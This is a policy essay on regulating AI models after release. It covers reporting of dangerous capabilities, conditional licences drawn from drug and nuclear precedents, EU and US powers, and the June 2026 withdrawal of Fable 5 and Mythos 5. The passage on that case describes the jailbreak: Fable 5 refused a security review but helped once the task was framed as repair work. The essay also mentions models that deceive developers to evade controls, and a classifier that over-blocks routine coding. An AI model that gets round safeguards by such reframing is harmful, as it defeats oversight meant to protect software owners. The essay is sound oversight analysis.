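Suppose a researcher shows on an isolated network that a model on public sale can defeat defences its developer thought it couldn't, and nobody is hurt. This is almost certainly not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth doesn't require harm, but covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls,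 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It doesn't apply here because the model broke into the practice network at the researcher's request and didn't deceive its developer.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours doesn't apply here, because it covers only incidents. The EU's rules on serious incidents don't apply either, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to.

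The discovery could still create other duties. In Europe, a company that signed the Code would have to consider whether the discovery had undermined its case for the model's safety and, if so, update its report to the AI Office. In California, large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, so a developer that discovered a catastrophic capability could not keep claiming the model lacked it. But the developer could stay silent about the discovery, and the state might not learn of it until the developer next released a model and published the required report.

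How serious a discovery is depends on the developer's original safety case, as Zero Energy shows. OpenAI had already said that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, so its argument for releasing the model presumably rested on safeguards. Zero Energy tested the model with those safeguards switched off, so its result doesn't undermine that argument. The same result would be far more serious for a company that had released a model because it believed the model lacked the capability.

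Limiting these laws to incidents gives up the chance to act on a capability that someone has demonstrated safely, before it causes harm. There are still reasonable arguments for the limit. A death or a stolen model is easier to define than a surprising capability. Researchers also find new uses for models every day, and requiring a report on each would make the important ones hard to find. Even a short, restricted report to the government would create another document that an attacker might steal.

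### Reporting adverse events

A broader reporting system could collect these discoveries. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes one modelled on those governments use for medicines, transport and digital security. Government staff would wait for developers, businesses and users to send reports, as drug regulators do with suspected side effects, and then search the reports for patterns.

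The designers of a reporting system must decide who reports which events, what information they give and how soon. They must also decide who may see that information, and what penalties or protections will persuade people to take part. Gailmard and colleagues recommend two tiers. Reporting would at first be compulsory only for a narrow set of very serious events. Reporting of lesser harms would be voluntary, which would keep costs down and build trust.

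The broader system would accept reports of discoveries that have harmed nobody. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from the same team, includes unexpected behaviour among the things developers and users could report. But a developer would probably send such a report to the voluntary tier, and the companies with the most embarrassing discoveries have the least reason to report them voluntarily.

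A useful report on a capability would contain enough detail for a stranger to repeat the result, including the exact model version, the tools and prompts, the state of the safeguards, the token budget, and the number of failed and successful attempts. It should also describe what a person contributed, how other models did on the same task, and any known faults in the test. For example, someone who read only that GPT-6.2 Astra had won 12 times out of 12 would not know about Zero Energy's router. The most dangerous details could go into a separate part that only a few officials can open.

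Gailmard and colleagues themselves warn that broad or vague rules could discourage people from reporting or bring in a flood of poor information. Cost is also a common objection. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Stanford HAI replies that governments could start small, share the work with partners and expand later, without creating a large new agency.

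That reply is convincing for collecting reports but less so for checking them. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at the median price cost only about $2,000, but building the network took five months. If an agency received 1,000 reports a year and each took a specialist a week to check, it would need about 20 specialists. At $250,000 each, they would cost half of that $10 million budget. A severity scale would help, because staff could grade the written reports first and reproduce only the most severe findings.

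Liability is harder to deal with, because a company may fear that its report will be used against it in court or that a regulator will punish it for what it admits. This gives it a reason not to investigate, since a company that never looked can say it didn't know. American aviation partly solves this problem by having NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect their reports of mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

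Legal protection for reporting would need tighter limits for AI companies than for pilots. A pilot who reports an error has little to gain from repeating it, but a company may profit from every day it keeps selling a dangerous model. A law could stop courts from using the report itself as an admission while leaving the company liable for what it did before and after. Victims could still sue with other evidence, and a company that reported a danger and then ignored it would have no protection.

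The compulsory tier could also require developers to report any reproduced result showing that their model has a dangerous capability their published assessment had ruled out, even if no harm has occurred. Few discoveries would qualify, so the burden would be small, and the regulator would learn of the cases where the original tests had given the wrong answer. A company could avoid the duty by never ruling anything out, but it would then have to justify safeguards for the capabilities it had left open.

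## Licences that can be changed after release

A regulator that learns of a dangerous capability needs the legal power to act. If its powers apply only before release, it can do little about a model already on sale except ask the developer for help. A conditional licence allows a company to release a product and imposes duties on that company. The regulator can tighten, suspend or withdraw the licence on new evidence. Drug and nuclear regulators have issued such licences for decades, and the cases that went badly show which details matter most.

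### The parts of a conditional licence

Suppose a developer gets permission to sell a hosted model because the model failed to break into a defended practice network. The licence would first set out the developer's duties, which might include monitoring usage, repeating the network test every three months with the best public tools, and reporting any result that contradicts the original one. It would then list events that trigger a formal review, such as a break-in that a second team has reproduced or a retest that the developer has missed. Because the licence lists these events, a review can begin without an argument over whether it is justified.

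After a review, the regulator could require a new safeguard, have the developer disconnect a tool, restrict the model to vetted customers, suspend it, or withdraw it permanently. A regulator needs the milder options because it will hesitate to act if all it can do is ban the product.

The licence also has to set who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, the model stays on sale during the investigation, whereas if the developer has to show that it is still safe, access stays narrow until it does. Let p be the chance that a report of a dangerous capability is right, H the expected harm during the investigation if the report is right, and C the cost of a temporary restriction, including the cost to defenders who lose a useful tool. The restriction is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C. If H is $1 billion and C is $50 million, it is worthwhile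 when p is above 5%. A regulator that had to show that the danger was more likely than not could not act until p was above 50%.

A licence with an expiry date lapses unless the developer makes a case for renewing it. The regulator then does not have to make a case against the model to take it off sale, as it would if the licence had no expiry date.

Finally, the developer needs a way to appeal, since the regulator may be wrong. If the restriction is suspended during the appeal, a developer can keep selling a dangerous model simply by appealing, but if it stays in force, a mistaken order can damage a business for months. The order could take effect immediately but lapse after, say, two weeks unless an independent panel reviews the evidence and agrees to extend it.

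### Makena's twelve years on a provisional approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, largely to get AIDS drugs to patients sooner. A company has to show that its drug improves a measure, such as tumour size or a laboratory result, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails. A regulator would likewise be letting an AI model out before the evidence is complete, though the missing evidence would be about danger, whereas for drugs it is usually about whether they work.

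Makena was an injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found practically no difference, with 11% of those on the drug giving birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo.

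| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| March 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the approval |

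The trial's results came eight years after the drug's approval, although the company had started the trial in 2009. The four years after that are harder to excuse, because the FDA already had the result it had asked for. The manufacturer used its right to a hearing, and the procedure let it keep selling the drug while it made its case. Most of the women in the confirmatory trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth. The manufacturer argued that the drug might therefore still help American women at higher risk, but it had no good evidence of this.

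Congress changed the rules in December 2022, two months after the hearing. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and a company that doesn't pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law. Congress also replaced the full hearing with a shorter procedure, in which the company gets written notice, a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a deputy, and a chance to appeal in writing.

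Makena was an extreme case, but late trials were common. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of those had missed an original completion date. Conditional licences for AI would have the same problem with retests. The closest equivalent of the 2022 reform would be to refuse the licence until the developer has hired the testers, set aside the computing power and fixed the date of the first retest.

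### Yearly renewal in Europe

The European Union's version, the conditional marketing authorisation, expires after one year. The company has to apply for renewal six months before then and report on the studies it owes, so the first renewal is based on about six months of evidence. Once the company has supplied all the required evidence, it can get a standard authorisation.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed the first ten years of the conditional authorisation scheme, from 2006 to 2016. Of the 30 conditional authorisations granted, 11 had become standard ones, 17 were still conditional and two had ended for commercial reasons. Regulators had not revoked or suspended any. These totals are consistent with the agency choosing its drugs very well, but also with it finding renewals difficult to refuse.

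A later case suggests that refusing to renew an authorisation is difficult. The EU authorised Translarna in 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal wasting disease. The company's later trials did not confirm the benefit. The EMA's expert committee first recommended against renewal in September 2023, the company asked for a re-examination, and the European Commission sent the question back to the committee. The authorisation ended in March 2025. Families had few alternatives and many wanted to keep the drug, so letting the authorisation lapse felt like taking the drug away, even if the law treated it as expiry.

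AI models also gain users who depend on them, so an expiry date wouldn't make the decision automatic. The licence period would have to be much shorter, because a model may go out of general use within a year or two. A developer with a one-year licence might face only one renewal, based on evidence from the model's first six months.

### Changing the licence of a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants get an initial licence of 40 years, and its terms would become outdated if they couldn't change as engineering knowledge improved. US law therefore allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend a licence through new rules or through orders to a single plant. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public safety requires it, and the owner can demand a hearing afterwards.

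The backfit rule limits this power. When the NRC wants an existing plant to add or change something, it normally has to show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can ignore cost if the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection of the public or to comply with existing rules. In March 2012, for example, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power because it considered this necessary for adequate protection. All plants had to comply by the end of 2016.

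A similar rule would reassure AI developers that a regulator couldn't keep inventing new requirements. But the cost test needs an estimate of how much harm a new safeguard would prevent, and no one has such an estimate for a newly discovered capability. Regulators would therefore probably rely mostly on the exception for adequate protection, so the licence should define adequate protection in advance. It could say that protection is no longer adequate once someone has reproduced a dangerous capability that the developer's assessment had ruled out.

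The power to change a licence helps only if the regulator understands what has happened. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system was full and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power. After about 20 minutes the operators noticed the open valve and shut off the leak, and nothing was damaged.

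An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw how dangerous the mistake would have been at full power. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell every plant with that type of reactor not to cut the cooling too early. Colleagues raised a technical question about his instructions that nobody resolved, and the company did not send the warning. An NRC inspector who was worried about Davis-Besse also struggled to get his agency's attention and did not reach two of its commissioners until March 22, 1979. Six days later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators cut the emergency cooling, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

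The NRC had the power to order new instructions throughout those 18 months, and within two months of the accident it had issued orders covering the other Babcock & Wilcox plants. The failure was in passing on information about a harmless event at one plant to the people running the others. AI has the same weakness because the reporting laws in California and New York leave out events such as a laboratory demonstration that harms nobody.

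In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of December because they suspected cracks in parts that pass through the top of the reactor. The owner wanted to wait until the next refuelling, and they settled on mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in practice demanded absolute proof of a problem before closing a plant, although the law allowed it to close one if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The inspector general also found that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision.

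### What the European Commission can order

The EU has the clearest written power to act on an AI model after release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand measures against a risk before anyone has been hurt, but only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which roughly means one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert, and the Commission can require access to the model for the evaluation.

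The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The law calls the Commission's demand a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but doing so doesn't by itself suspend the decision.

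The duties on developers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short a time to show how willing the Commission is to use its strongest measure, or how long the preceding steps take. The law sets no expiry date for a model's permission, so the Commission has to start every case itself. A recall would also not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

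### The American framework that nobody can read

The United States has no law like Article 93. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires the national security agencies to build a secret benchmark of AI models' hacking skills. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, they must then design a voluntary framework in which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before release, so the order covers the period before a model goes on sale. Within weeks, however, the government had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

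A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted this. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a nominally voluntary licensing regime that is compulsory in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agrees and adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

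Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important for monitoring because Britain's AISI has produced much of the best public evidence about American models.

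The framework may contain triggers, a standard of proof and a way to appeal, but if so the public can't check whether the government follows them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this as part of a style of government that relies on broad presidential discretion rather than ordinary rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but calls what happened in June "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Its writer suspects that the government was partly punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military uses of Claude. Even if the suspicion is wrong, it is hard to rebut while the rules are secret. A published licence would at least let people check a decision against the licence's conditions.

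The administration has followed the order with further measures. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### What Congress is considering

Three bills would write the US government's powers over AI into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the debate is about the decision to release a model, so the table separates that decision from what could happen after release. The table also includes a narrower bill on shutting down AI systems.

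| Proposal | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Checks by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Incident reports and continuing assessments, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | The developer needs approval, after independent checks | Depends on how easily the regulator can withdraw an approval |
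| SAFE AI Act (draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding standards | Emergency orders to halt, and liability for a model's unintended actions |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | The developer must build in a way to slow or stop the system | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Reversal of a release that fails safety standards, in the June essay |

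The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, scaled its duties to the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists "ongoing assessments" and incident reporting among them. Both resemble duties in a conditional licence. But a duty to reassess a model achieves little unless a bad result has consequences, and a bad result is harder to define without binding standards.

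The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to a release on Targeted News Service, comes closest to a licence in the ordinary sense. Hashim and colleagues say it in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. Its value after release depends on details that get less attention than the approval requirement, such as whether a developer could keep selling a model during an appeal. The drug Makena also needed approval, but was still slow to be removed from the market.

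The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three, and the only one with a Republican backer. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would start almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five months. For more than a year, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the means to find out whether that was necessary. The Secretary would therefore either rarely use the power or use it on weak evidence.

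The AI Kill Switch Act deals with the last of the five steps between a discovery and protection, making a decision take effect. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Throttling is useful because it gives officials a milder option than a shutdown. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the shutdown power would cover systems that the Department of Homeland Security considers capable of causing catastrophic harm, so officials could act before the harm occurred. Developers of open-weight models can't shut down other people's copies, so applying the bill to them without an exception could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models.

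### Amodei's changing proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made several proposals in 2026 that differ on what should happen after release. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting releases "blocked or reversed" if the models don't meet high safety standards. Reversing a release implies a power over models already on sale. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework called for independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and for authority to block or delay their deployment.

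A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress leaked in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold like this is hard to apply to a newly discovered capability. AISI's tests established that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened practice network, but someone would still have to estimate how many real networks attackers would reach and what they would destroy, and the developer could dispute every step of that estimate. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release.

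Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), names five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. Evaluators inside companies are the most useful of the five after release, because they work there all year and could notice a new capability between scheduled reviews.

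The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. A wait gives testers time to find problems before the model influences another one, but customers could already be using the model by then.

Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's overall approach to safety is badly inadequate, but he agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability partly makes up for a slow regulator, because a company that keeps selling a model after learning of a new danger could owe damages to the victims even if its licence still allowed the sale.

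None of this is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the prospects for a bill. But Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could still resist a bill. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, written for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly.

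### Whether AI suits a licence at all

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy between AI and drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple application of this approach would suit advanced AI badly. The regulator would struggle to define the product, since other people can retrain a model or build it into larger systems. Nobody can put probabilities on many of the possible harms, so the regulator would not know what the experiments should measure. The harms can also spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may share responsibility for a single system.

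Licence conditions that apply after release help with uncertainty about harms, because the regulator doesn't have to foresee every harm at the start. But they make it harder to define the product, because the regulator has to keep track of it as it changes instead of identifying it once for approval. If a developer connects its model to a new tool in March, someone must decide whether the January licence still covers it. The licence would have to name the version, the tools and the safeguards, and say which changes need a fresh assessment. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to solve some of these problems, which is an argument for starting with a limited scheme and revising it.

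Investors worry that a regulator that can easily revoke a licence could wipe out their return, because a company spends heavily on a model before it earns anything. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month for a year, and there is a 5% chance that the regulator withdraws it after three months. The expected loss is 5% of $900 million, or $45 million, which is less than 4% of the year's revenue. If investors fear a 40% chance because the rules are secret, the expected loss is $360 million, or 30% of the year's revenue.

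Much of the damage therefore comes from unpredictability, and the present American system is unpredictable. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that case-by-case interventions without clear rules were creating major uncertainty for the industry. A licence with published triggers and mild first responses would probably worry investors less than the present system does. The law should also specify what right the developer acquires and when, because courts may require a fuller hearing before the government takes away something a company already holds.

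Clear rules would not resolve the concern about foreign competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Restricting one hosted model does less good if customers, including dangerous ones, can switch to an equivalent model without conditions. The restriction still helps while the restricted model is more capable than the unrestricted ones.

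Other critics think the conditions would be too weak in practice, and the record of drug and nuclear regulation supports them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that one proposed check before release would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Capacity matters even more after release, because the regulator has to follow old models while new ones arrive. But the institute counts only roughly five leading developers, and it suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If each developer had three models on sale and each model were retested every quarter, there would be 60 retests a year, which a well-funded agency could manage.

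The licence can also give the developer a reason to retest on time. If a retest is late, access could automatically narrow to vetted customers until the results arrive. The regulator then wouldn't need the time or the will to punish a missed deadline. The NRC's reluctance in 2001 would have mattered less if the plant's permission to run had expired automatically unless it was inspected.

Some critics accuse companies like Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that they want regulation because it would keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei had acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that his support for regulation drew this accusation. The concern is reasonable, because retests and lawyers cost about the same for a small company as for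 a large one. Exempting models below a computing threshold, as Anthropic proposed, would protect most small companies, but it would also exempt a dangerous model trained cheaply.

Hashim makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic let its business interests weaken the rules it would have to follow. Both accusations can be partly true, since a company may want rules that are strict enough to burden newcomers but loose enough not to stop its own releases. One can check both by asking whom each clause would have restrained. A high threshold for blocking a model mainly protects companies whose models are strong enough to come near it. A rule that compliance is no defence in court exposes the same companies to lawsuits, so Amodei's support for it is some evidence against Hashim's accusation.

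## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never done this before. The case included every step from a discovery to a change in access, and each side has given its own account of why it happened.

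| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
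| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved US organisations |

### What Amazon's researchers found

Just after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

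Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest outside description. Moussouris runs a security company, and Anthropic had sent her the research paper. She writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

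This was an unblocked capability. Anthropic already knew about the model's hacking skill from its tests and had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of it. Amazon called the safeguards into question. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests.

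Anthropic argued that the safeguards had barely failed. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it said Amazon's technique had unblocked only requests within that margin, not dangerous ones.

### From a warning to a shutdown in about a day

Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about an unrelated topic, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies. On this account, the government learned of the jailbreak largely by luck, and the news went to the Treasury instead of CAISI, the government's testing centre.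 But Nolan also cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next day, Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details about the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

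David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that the government had told the company this release would be the first test of the June executive order. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

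### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, breaking it could bring criminal penalties, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

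Officials apparently intended the models to go offline. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that evening after realising this would have to happen, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

Export law is an awkward way to recall a product. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The department based the order on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department didn't explain which military uses the models would enable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch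 for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis at least plausible. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The department did not publish its letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it on June 16.

### What the tests established

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could reproduce Amazon's findings. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that gives the lowest grade to a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do.

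These retests are good evidence that attackers gained nothing from what Amazon had demonstrated. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique, because a successful demonstration shows only the least that a technique can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe anyone trying it on harder tasks, such as attacking well-defended software with no known flaws. Fox Business, by contrast, reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but gives no technical evidence.

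The government made some checks before it acted. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official as saying that the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Any checks between Amazon's call and the order took about a day. The comparison with weaker models, which matters most for judging severity, was still disputed when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline.

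Most independent security specialists who spoke publicly opposed the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". On the other side, a researcher outside Amazon also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. The opponents' evidence has limits too, because Moussouris got the paper from Anthropic and, she writes, her colleagues who signed the letter had not read it.

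### A new classifier and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback, because a model that can't find and repair flaws is of little use to people defending software.

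Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's retests, had identified the same flaws. Unless the retests overlooked something, blocking the technique did little for security and mainly changed which model handles these requests.

Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it do more. These accounts can both be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to block one technique. Both are second-hand, however, and come from a company that wanted to resume sales and an official who was defending the order.

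### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of June 26 let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

Amazon's jailbreak doesn't easily explain why the government restricted Mythos 5, since Anthropic had already lifted some safeguards for that model's few users. Officials were also worried about foreign access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they suspected a China-linked group of having used it, although the basis for their suspicion was unclear. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over a foreign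 telecommunications company's access to Mythos.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story, quotes his summary of what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models
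- tell the government about any malicious activity.

In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them. It would report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the safeguards it built in response. It also offered computing power for joint research and committed to working towards a voluntary industry standard.

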